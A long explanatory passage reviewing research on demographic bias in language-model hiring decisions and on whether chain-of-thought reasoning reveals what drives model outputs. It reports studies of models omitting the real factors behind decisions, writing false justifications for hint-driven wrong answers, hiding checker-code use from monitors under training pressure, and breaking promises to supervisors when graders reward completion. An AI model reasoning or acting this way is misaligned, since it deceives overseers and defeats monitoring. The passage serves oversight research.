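For every group, the split budget reached more people than VRS in the vast majority of comparisons, and at a lower cost per person. The team doesn't present it as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. If an ad costs 1 cent per man and 2 cents per woman, spending $10 on each group reaches 1,000 men and 500 women, while reaching equal numbers with the same $20 would mean about 667 of each. Splitting the money is in this respect an easier target than matching the ratios,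 which could explain part of its advantage in total reach. It can't explain all of it, because the women in the example would do better under equal numbers, while in the experiment every group usually did better under the split. The extra cost of VRS therefore seems to come at least partly from how Meta built it.

The split is also much easier to inspect. The adjustment consists of four amounts of money that the advertiser sets, and the advertiser gets a separate bill and viewer count for each group. Anyone who thinks the amounts are wrong can dispute them. VRS spreads the corresponding choices over thousands of auctions, and even Meta's engineers would have to reconstruct them from logs to work out what a group's impressions cost.

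Splitting the budget by demographic group would be hard for housing ads. Few landlords have a list of potential tenants sorted by race and sex, and Meta's rules forbid housing advertisers to target by sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf, using the estimates of race it already makes. But that would mean assigning each user to a group before showing the ad, which Meta designed VRS to avoid. In the settlement, Meta proposed to use sex and estimated race only in aggregate measurements. A version that anyone could understand would therefore have to handle the individual labels that the present version keeps away from the controller. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to split a budget when demographic data are missing for some of the people an ad could reach.

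### After June 2026

The settlement's duties applied only for its term, which the joint letter set to end on June 27, 2026. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, has no entries after January 2023, and so no sign of an early end or an extension. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest from October 2024. Reviews were due every four months, so several more should have followed.

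In May 2026, *Into the Unknown* still said that VRS ran on housing, job and credit ads and corrected for age as well as sex and race. Searches in December 2026 found no statement from Meta or the Justice Department about whether the system continued after the term ended. If Meta has kept the system, the company can now choose its own targets for housing ads, as it already did for job and credit ads, and no longer has to send the counts to anyone. An outsider could still repeat the paired-ad test for $40 a pair.

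## Language models that screen applicants and do not mention race or sex

No public evidence shows that developers of general-purpose language models have set a demographic target for hiring decisions, as the Justice Department and Meta did for housing ads. But when researchers give these models job applications that differ only in the applicant's race or sex, many of the models favour one group by a few percentage points. Post-training seems to strengthen the preference, and the models' written reasons usually leave it out. These studies are evidence that training can lead a model to favour one group without its written reasons showing this. They don't show what a model would write if a developer trained it to meet an explicit quota.

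### Ten models before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with known education, experience, grades and skills, and a résumé for each candidate. Each résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not, with these details stated near the top. Each model compared 400 pairs of candidates per occupation and answered "1" or "2".

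The two candidates in a pair also had different qualifications, so the researchers separated the effects with a regression. Apart from a term for the order of the résumés, it is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \sum_d \beta_d\,(d_i-d_j) + \delta\cdot(X_i-X_j),$$

where $d$ marks membership of a group and $X$ holds the qualifications. In the 20 instruction-tuned models, β for women was 0.119. The odds of choosing a woman over an equally qualified man were therefore $e^{0.119}$, or 1.13 to 1. This is what the paper means by selecting women 13% more often: the woman wins about 53 of every 100 such comparisons. Black candidates had an advantage of 8% over matched white candidates, and disabled candidates were at a disadvantage of 6%. Every instruction-tuned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, while the effect of disability varied in direction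 from model to model.

Human employers behave differently. In past experiments with made-up applications, they gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants, disabled applicants 41% fewer than others, and women 4% more than men.

To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with the pretrained versions they came from. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are easy to misread, because the pretrained models chose almost at random and so gave little weight to anything. Post-training made the models respond to qualifications too:

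| Factor | Weight before | Weight after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |

Measured in years of education, the advantage for women barely changed, rising from 1.2 years to 1.3, and the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Much of the increase therefore comes from models responding more strongly to everything in the résumé. Still, the weights on being a woman and being Black grew somewhat faster than the weight on any qualification, and the absolute size of the weight affects a rejected applicant.

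Some newer models show no significant gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone screen, using pairs of profiles that were identical except for the names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured white names or men. Most of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. However, the evidence for an apparent reversal after 2023 includes only one early model, and other audits have found gaps in different directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one audit in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women, and another in which résumé-retrieval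 systems favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

### Training data and internal state

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the difference between groups in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose data is fully open. They used a language model to classify the 110,295 safety examples in the instruction-tuning data, which make up about 5% of that data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The differences were larger in examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

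They also measured how a group label affects the model's internal state. They started with two candidates labelled as white, male and non-disabled, changed one label on the first candidate, and measured how far this moved the internal state toward the answer "1", both before and after post-training. At the final layer of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training shifted the effect by 0.267 in favour of women, 0.440 in favour of Black candidates and 0.083 against disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disabled candidates was slightly in their favour, though smaller than the other two.

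Disability ranks below the other groups in the data, the internal state and the decisions. But three groups are too few to establish that the data caused the difference. The models in this study answered with a single digit, so the study contains no evidence about the reasons they would have given.

### Reasons that leave out race and sex

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined the reasons. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination. With short, generic prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as in earlier studies.

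The gaps appeared when the researchers made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, job locations and text from its careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B went from a 2-point gap in interview rates to an 11-point gap in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company details and instruction. All the gaps that appeared favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, although the gaps between women and men were generally smaller.

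The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted praise for diversity from the text taken from Meta's careers page, so that praise probably doesn't explain the direction of the gaps. Explicit warnings against favouring disadvantaged groups, which appeared in two of the four instructions, didn't reliably prevent the gaps either.

The gap disappeared in the three commercial models when they were asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of applicants. For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found race or sex given as a reason.

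Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male applicants when the limit on interviews was less strict. Changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and it did not acknowledge race or sex in its reasoning about any of those résumés. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable government IT experience, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly citing his lack of experience at modern tech companies.

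Zero mentions in 63 cases is strong evidence that the models don't mention race or sex, though a true rate of up to about 5% could produce the same result. Some of the flips may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning is more revealing on tasks too hard to solve without it. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can decide first and then write a plausible justification.

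### Removing the directions for race and sex

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal state. In many language models, a concept such as sex corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of internal states, with states for men lying further along it than states for women. They used affine concept editing, which moves every applicant's state to the same point along that direction.

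To find the direction, the researchers averaged the internal states over prompts about each of two groups. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$. The direction $u$ is their difference, with each component divided by its usual spread and the whole scaled to length one. The neutral point is halfway between the groups:

$$b = \tfrac12\,(r_+\cdot u + r_-\cdot u).$$

When the model reads a résumé, the program replaces each internal state $v$ with

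$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Suppose the two groups average 3 and 1 along $u$, so that $b$ is 2. An applicant at 2.8 and another at 1.1 both move to 2, and the components at right angles to $u$ stay the same. The program does this for race and for sex, at every layer and every token.

The researchers calculated the directions from an older set of synthetic prompts, then applied them in four open models screening real résumés. The gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. The edit also worked when the résumé had no name but listed an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, the models had favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

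One side effect was lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B 0.5, Gemma-3 27B 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B 3.7. Overall interview rates also changed, by at most 1.8 points with generic prompts. With realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if two groups are the same size, closing even a 15-point gap by changing only one group's rate moves the overall rate by 7.5 points, so Gemma-3 12B's rise of 13.5 points must also have another cause.

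A developer can publish the directions and the formula, so this adjustment is much easier to inspect than one that training has spread across a network. But it doesn't make the model's reasoning any more informative, and outsiders can't apply it without access to the model's internal state. It also works only on factors that somebody has thought to look for.

### A search for factors that models don't mention

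In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that search. They looked for unverbalized biases, which are factors that measurably shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its reasoning. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

First, a language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might influence a decision, such as sex, the ethnic association of a name or fluency in Spanish. A second language model writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, for example one with a man's name and one with a woman's. A third discards a factor if the two versions also differ in other ways. The procedure also drops any factor that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers. For each remaining factor, the tested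 model reasons about both versions of each application and makes a decision on each.

McNemar's test then uses only the pairs in which the decision flipped. Let $b$ now be the number of pairs in which only the woman succeeds, and $c$ the number in which only the man does. If sex has no effect, the two should be about equal. A common form of the statistic, which Gao and colleagues also used, is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

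Suppose 60 of 1,000 decisions flip, 45 in favour of the woman and 15 in favour of the man. Women then have a 3-point advantage, and the statistic is $29^2/60$, or 14.0. The threshold for a single test at the usual 5% level is 3.8. But a program that tests 90 factors would often find a significant one by chance, so it divides the 5% by 90, which raises the threshold to about 12. A split of 40 to 20 would give a statistic of 6.0, which is below that threshold.

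Finally, another language model checks whether the reasoning for the flipped pairs cites the factor as a justification. If the reasoning does so in more than 30% of those pairs, the factor doesn't count as unverbalized. The limit is above zero because the checking model makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers on 84 of 100 samples.

To check the procedure, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and either hide or state the reason. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones.

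They then tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications:

| Task | Models with an unmentioned preference for women | Size, in points | Models with an unmentioned preference for racial, ethnic or religious minorities | Size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
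| University admission | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

The models rarely cited these factors even when the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often for applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority, and cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the flipped cases. For religion, the gap was 3.7 points and the citation rate was 12.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted women to university 4.3 points more often than men and cited sex in 10.9% of the flipped cases.

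Models mentioned other factors more often. On loans, 107 factors significantly shifted the decisions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and it cited 104 of them often enough for the procedure to exclude them. QwQ-32B, which comes from the same base model but was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, cited 96 of 99. Reasoning training made no visible difference here, although reasoning models more often disclose that they followed a hint researchers planted in the prompt.

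Of the 52 unverbalized biases in the whole study, 46 concerned sex, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favoured women or minorities. The other six concerned Spanish, English proficiency and formal writing. The 46 include several versions of the same test, and the researchers had told the model proposing the factors that it should look for protected attributes. The total therefore overstates the share of unverbalized biases that concern demographics.

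Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it cited diversity in an applicant's favour, while in loan decisions it called demographic details "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts such a denial as a mention, so a model that denied race mattered could pass even if race influenced its decisions.

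The test also needs a lot of data. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them flipped, and a strict significance level of 0.1%, it reliably detects only gaps of about 4.6 points or more. An employer who reads the reasoning behind a few dozen rejections will see ordinary reasons and have no way to tell that the decisions favor one group.

### Differences that appear only inside the model

A test of decisions can also miss differences in how a model represents people. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote one set of sentences in which a user sounds like an expert and another in which the user sounds like a novice. They subtracted the model's average internal state on the novice set from its average on the expert set, and used the resulting direction to score how expert a user appears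 to the model. They then added phrases such as "I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions about 20 professions.

Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The researchers measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers, which hardly varied by race or sex. But when they pushed Gemma-2-2B's internal state up or down along the expertise direction in a hiring task, the share of applicants accepted rose from 50% to 75% or fell to 25%.

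The evidence of hidden differences is much weaker for hiring than for answers to questions. Fuentes and Mueller say that internal signals differed by group while hiring rates did not, but their detailed results show no significant differences in either. With only 111 résumés, the acceptance rates for Gemma-2-9B are uncertain by about 8 points in each direction, so the study could easily have missed gaps as large as those Arcuschin and colleagues found.

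### Balance, advocacy or inference

Post-training might have given the models something like a tacit quota, an aim at balanced outcomes that no developer wrote down. Arcuschin and colleagues hypothesize that training against worse outcomes for marginalized groups may overshoot. A tacit quota should make models favour women most in jobs where women are rare, but Wang and colleagues found no such pattern. Between the occupations with the smallest and largest shares of women, the effect of post-training on the female advantage changed by −0.017, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to +0.03. Since post-training raised the advantage by 0.10 on average, an aim at balance could explain some of the increase but probably not most of it. For Black candidates, the estimate is also close to zero, and its sign is the opposite of what an aim at balance would predict.

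Findings on pay are also a problem for this explanation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, and rated the women as more qualified, but recommended paying them less. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that male versions of matched résumés received salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher than female versions, in every combination of model and recruiter role tested. A general aim at balance should also have narrowed these differences and helped disabled candidates.

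The models may instead be imitating advocacy in their training data. This fits the low ranking of disability in the Olmo 3 data, but less advocacy should lead to a smaller advantage, not a growing penalty. The data also contain about 10% more advocacy for racial equality than for gender equality, yet the models favor women more strongly than they favor Black candidates. Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, but because the Olmo 3 data are public, researchers could do so by post-training copies of the model with and without the advocacy texts.

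Another possibility is that the models use group membership as evidence about a candidate's ability, which economists call statistical discrimination. An employer may assume that a woman with a strong record overcame more obstacles and is therefore more able than a man with the same record, but expect less of a woman whose résumé contains little information. Wang and colleagues found both patterns. General skills counted for more on the résumés of women, Black candidates and disabled candidates, and post-training more than tripled this extra weight for women and Black candidates. When a résumé listed no work experience, which also hid the candidate's skills, post-training added a penalty for all three groups.

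Statistical inference explains these details better than a simple preference for certain groups, because such a preference wouldn't depend on how much the résumé reveals. But statistical inference doesn't explain where the models got their assumptions, which could come from the same advocacy texts. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether the assumptions are accurate.

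## Penalties on answers that also change the written reasoning

The hiring studies found models that left race and sex out of their stated reasons, but couldn't show which part of training caused the omission. Researchers have more control when they put the deciding factor in the prompt or choose the reward themselves. These experiments set no target share or average across outputs, but they are evidence about how training on answers changes the chain of thought.

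### Planted hints

In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or made-up metadata that contained the answer. Others began "you have gained unauthorized access to the system" and then gave the answer. When a hint had influenced a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

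The researchers then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its reasoning and report more of it. Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test settings it disclosed this less than 2% of the time. It often wrote an argument that the wrong answer was right.

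Other models mention hints much more often. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models. The hints changed about 29% of the answers, and the rate at which models acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The measured rate also depends on the classification method, as three methods applied to the same chains of thought gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

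Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. A network spreads its computation over a vast number of internal values, so any readable account must omit most of it. They took chains of thought that had omitted a hint, mainly from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and replaced the whole text with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the original text had contributed to them. They also tested whether repeated sampling would produce a mention of the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention it was nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples hardly raised the chance for hints in metadata or marked with black squares.

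The objection is fair, and Zaman and Srivastava claim only that an omission doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. But an incomplete explanation leaves an adjustment unreported just as a false one does, and a monitor usually reads only one chain of thought per decision. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent tries will produce at least one mention 89% of the time, but a monitor who reads only one will find no mention 87% of the time.

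A different reply is that the difficulty of the task matters. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out that a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing down any chain of thought (CoT). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues that took some work to decipher. One clue was an email exchange about a brainteaser, and adding 4 to the brainteaser's solution gave the answer to the problem. Among 21,272 transcripts in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the researchers found only three in which it plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its steps. They also had another model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the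 genuine solutions.

The detector caught about 99% of cases even when the clue was trivial, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. A monitor of hiring decisions lacks this advantage, because an ordinary reason for a rejection has no missing step to notice. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have led them to mention the clues more often.

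### Penalizing only the answer

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, published in 2025, Drori, Marks and colleagues tested whether a penalty on a model's answer can change its reasoning as well. They trained models with the reward

$$R(y) = T(y) - P(y),$$

where $T$ rewards a correct answer and $P$ is a penalty if the answer $y$ mentions a certain behaviour. The chain of thought earned no reward or penalty of its own. (Developers can also penalize the reasoning directly, which has different effects.) The researchers designed the tasks so that the model needed the behaviour to succeed. If accuracy stays high while a monitor finds the behaviour less often in the reasoning, the model is still doing it and has stopped writing about it. They call this effect, in which a penalty on answers also changes the reasoning text, feedback spillover. They ran each test ten times and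 averaged the results.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, worked on a text puzzle in a computer terminal and submitted its answer to a checking program. The program accepted only a randomly chosen answer, so the model had to read that answer in the program's code. One penalty applied whenever the model used the word "verifier" outside its reasoning. The other applied when a language model judged that the text outside the reasoning mentioned reading the code. With either penalty, Qwen3-8B kept submitting the accepted answer almost every time, but a monitor found fewer mentions of the code in its reasoning.

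In the team's earlier experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the puzzle was to find the largest connected area in a grid. Early in training, the model wrote that the code gave the answer as 7. Later it wrote about examining the grid again and didn't mention the code. It submitted the accepted answer 82.6% of the time with the penalty, compared with 93.8% without it. When the team penalized the phrase "ground truth" instead, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model typically wrote "answer" in its place. Penalizing a single phrase can therefore make reasoning look more obfuscated than it is, so the results with a judge are better evidence.

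In the second task, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. For example, in a simpler case than those in the experiment, the derivative of $(x-1)^2(x+2)$ is $3x^2-3$ when expanded and $3(x-1)(x+1)$ when factored. The model usually expanded first and then factored. Training penalized the model if the expanded form appeared in its answer, and afterward that form disappeared from its reasoning too. This is weaker evidence of obfuscation because the prompt included examples of the product rule, which gives the factored form without a full expansion, so a model that had switched to that method would have had no expansion to write down.

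In the third task, which again used hints, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose "correct" answer the researchers had chosen at random and stated in a hint, for example as something a professor had said. A judge penalized answers that mentioned the hint. The model then mentioned the hint much less often in its reasoning, although it still took its answer from the hint.

### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

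A model with weights θ first writes a chain of thought $c$ in response to a prompt $x$, then an answer $y$. Reinforcement learning changes the weights along the policy gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(c\mid x) \;+\; (T-P)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a text, and each $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta$ is the change in weights that would make that text more likely. The term with $c$ adjusts the reasoning, and the term with $y$ adjusts the answer. $P$ appears in both, although it depends only on the answer.

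Suppose that half of a model's chains of thought mention the checking code and half don't, and that all of them lead to a correct answer worth 1 point. An answer that mentions the code loses a point. This happens 60% of the time when the reasoning mentions the code and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.9. Training therefore makes reasoning that doesn't mention the code more common, because the answers that follow it are less likely to be penalized. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover.

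Spillover can also be parametric, meaning it occurs because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A change that makes the word "verifier" less likely in answers may make it less likely everywhere, even if the reasoning has no influence on how the answer is worded.

Each cause suggests a remedy. For the shared weights, the researchers used two models, one to write the reasoning and one to write the answer, an idea that Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed earlier. For conditional spillover, they removed $P$ from the part of the gradient that adjusts the reasoning, which they call reward targeting. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1 point and training would favour neither. With both remedies, and φ for the weights of the model that writes the answer, the two updates are

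$$\mathbb{E}\big[T\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(c\mid x)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,\nabla_\phi \ln \pi_\phi(y\mid x,c)\big].$$

In the terminal task, the two remedies together eliminated the spillover, and the reward stayed high. In the polynomial task, they restored most of the missing derivatives without changing the reward. In the task with hints, every remedy lowered the reward. The combination kept mentions of the hint about as common as without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. Running two models also takes more computing, and training took 30% longer in an early test.

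### Silence without a penalty on mentions

Removing penalties on what the answer mentions may not be enough. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three larger models (20 to 120 billion parameters) on rewards that contradicted the task, without penalizing them for mentioning anything. For comparison, they trained copies of each model on a reward that matched the task. A monitor then read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

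The score in the table is the share of transcripts from wrongly rewarded models that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of transcripts from comparison models that it did not flag. A perfect monitor would score 1, and flagging by coin flip would score 0.25.

| Task in the prompt | What the reward favoured | Answers showing the rewarded behaviour | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Going over the limit | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
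| Score two AI-written responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing at least one | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the transcripts in which the model did what the faulty reward favoured. In the length task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mostly about how to stay within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt conclude that models mainly reason about the prompt's instructions, while training adjusts the answer to the reward. The prompt doesn't have to contradict the reward directly for this to happen, since the monitor did worse with two of the three models when they deleted the word limit from the prompt.

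The judging task is the closest of these to the hiring studies. The model learned to favour one of two groups of authors, and its reasoning rarely mentioned who had written the responses. A stronger monitor didn't help, because the reasoning contained little evidence of this preference.

As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt had a language model guess what the reward favoured from sample answers and their scores, then trained new copies to write reasoning that reflected this guess. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. But in the judging task the monitor also began to flag models trained on the correct reward, and its score reached only 0.15 to 0.44. (Rewarding a model for accurate reports is a more direct approach.)

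### From single answers to shares

Drori and colleagues used per-item penalties, but the gradient has the same form for a quota-like target. In Arabi and colleagues' method, for example, an answer scores well if it is rarer in the batch than the target requires. If the model reasons before answering, a good score also reinforces whatever reasoning came before the answer.

This doesn't necessarily train the model to leave sex or race out of its reasoning. Suppose a hiring model has to accept more women, and its prompt forbids discrimination. Reasoning that mentions an applicant's sex might make the model follow the prohibition and leave the decision unchanged, while a vague remark about her potential might lead to an acceptance. Training would then favour the vague remark, but it would favour open mentions of sex if those led to more acceptances. We can't tell from the gradient alone which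 is more likely in practice. The reasoning is more likely to omit sex and race if a grader also marks down answers that mention them, because that is a per-item penalty like the ones Drori and colleagues tested.

Drori and colleagues' models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, which also limits the comparison. A larger model that distinguishes more sharply between its reasoning and its answer might show less spillover. Yan and Hewitt's results suggest that size alone doesn't keep reasoning informative, but their experiments used a different kind of reward. Drori and colleagues' models could also do the task without writing the penalized text. METR's results suggest that leaving such text out is much harder when a model has to work through the behaviour in writing. Screening résumés or choosing the subject of a biography probably doesn't require that.

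A model may also learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. A late version broke it 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The evidence comes from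 one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. If the tendency is more general, a model might meet a demographic target only while it believes that a grader rewards the target, and its acceptance rates during testing would not reveal this.

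## Length limits and monitors applied to the reasoning itself

Developers can also reward or penalize the chain of thought directly. Some do this to save computing, since a model that writes 3,000 tokens before each answer needs much more than one that writes 1,000. Others want to discourage cheating. A monitor that reads the reasoning can detect a plan to cheat, and developers may be tempted to subtract points whenever it does. Either kind of pressure can teach a model to keep doing something but leave it out of its reasoning. Only one form of length control is a quota-like target, and the main experiments penalized texts one at a time, so they are evidence about how training pressure changes reasoning but apply to quotas only by analogy.

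### Prices, budgets and targets for length

Training can charge a small price for each token of reasoning, give no reward once the reasoning passes a fixed budget, or name a target length and penalize any distance from it. One formula covers both the price and the target:

$$R = T(y) - \alpha\,|n(c) - L|.$$

Here $T(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n(c)$ is the number of tokens in the chain of thought $c$, $L$ is the target length and α is the penalty per token. Setting $L$ to zero penalizes every token. With α = 0.0002 and $L$ = 1,000, a correct answer after 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, compared with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 when $L$ = 0.

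Suppose a model gets 90% of problems right when it writes 3,000 tokens and 60% when it writes 1,000. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0002 per token, long reasoning averages 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and short reasoning averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so training favors short reasoning even though it is 30 percentage points less accurate. With half that penalty, long reasoning gets the higher reward, 0.6 to 0.5. But with either penalty, a model that writes 1,000 tokens and still gets 90% right gets a higher reward than both. It could do this by cutting repetition, by carrying out some steps without writing them down, or by writing them in a shorthand that nobody else can read, and the reward would be the same in all three cases.

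A fixed budget is a per-item rule because every chain of thought has to meet it. The target in the formula also applies to each chain separately. If $L$ is 1,000, two chains of 500 and 1,500 tokens both lose points, although their average is exactly right. A penalty per token sets no target, but a developer can turn it into one by choosing a limit for the average length and adjusting α until the model meets it, as Dai and colleagues adjusted λ to hold down average harm. This quota-like target doesn't determine which problems get the long reasoning. A model could average 1,000 tokens by writing 9,100 on the hardest tenth of its problems and 100 on each of the others. If screening résumés is among the easy tasks, a monitor of hiring decisions would have 100 tokens to read. The published average wouldn't reveal this, but token counts for each type of request would.

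*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, used the same score as Yan and Hewitt to compare models at different levels of reasoning effort, and found that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable. Lowering a model's reasoning effort isn't the same as training it under a length penalty, though. A penalty may reduce monitorability more because it rewards shorthand, or less if it mainly removes padding.

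### A monitor's penalty in the reward

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested a penalty based on the content of a model's reasoning rather than its length.

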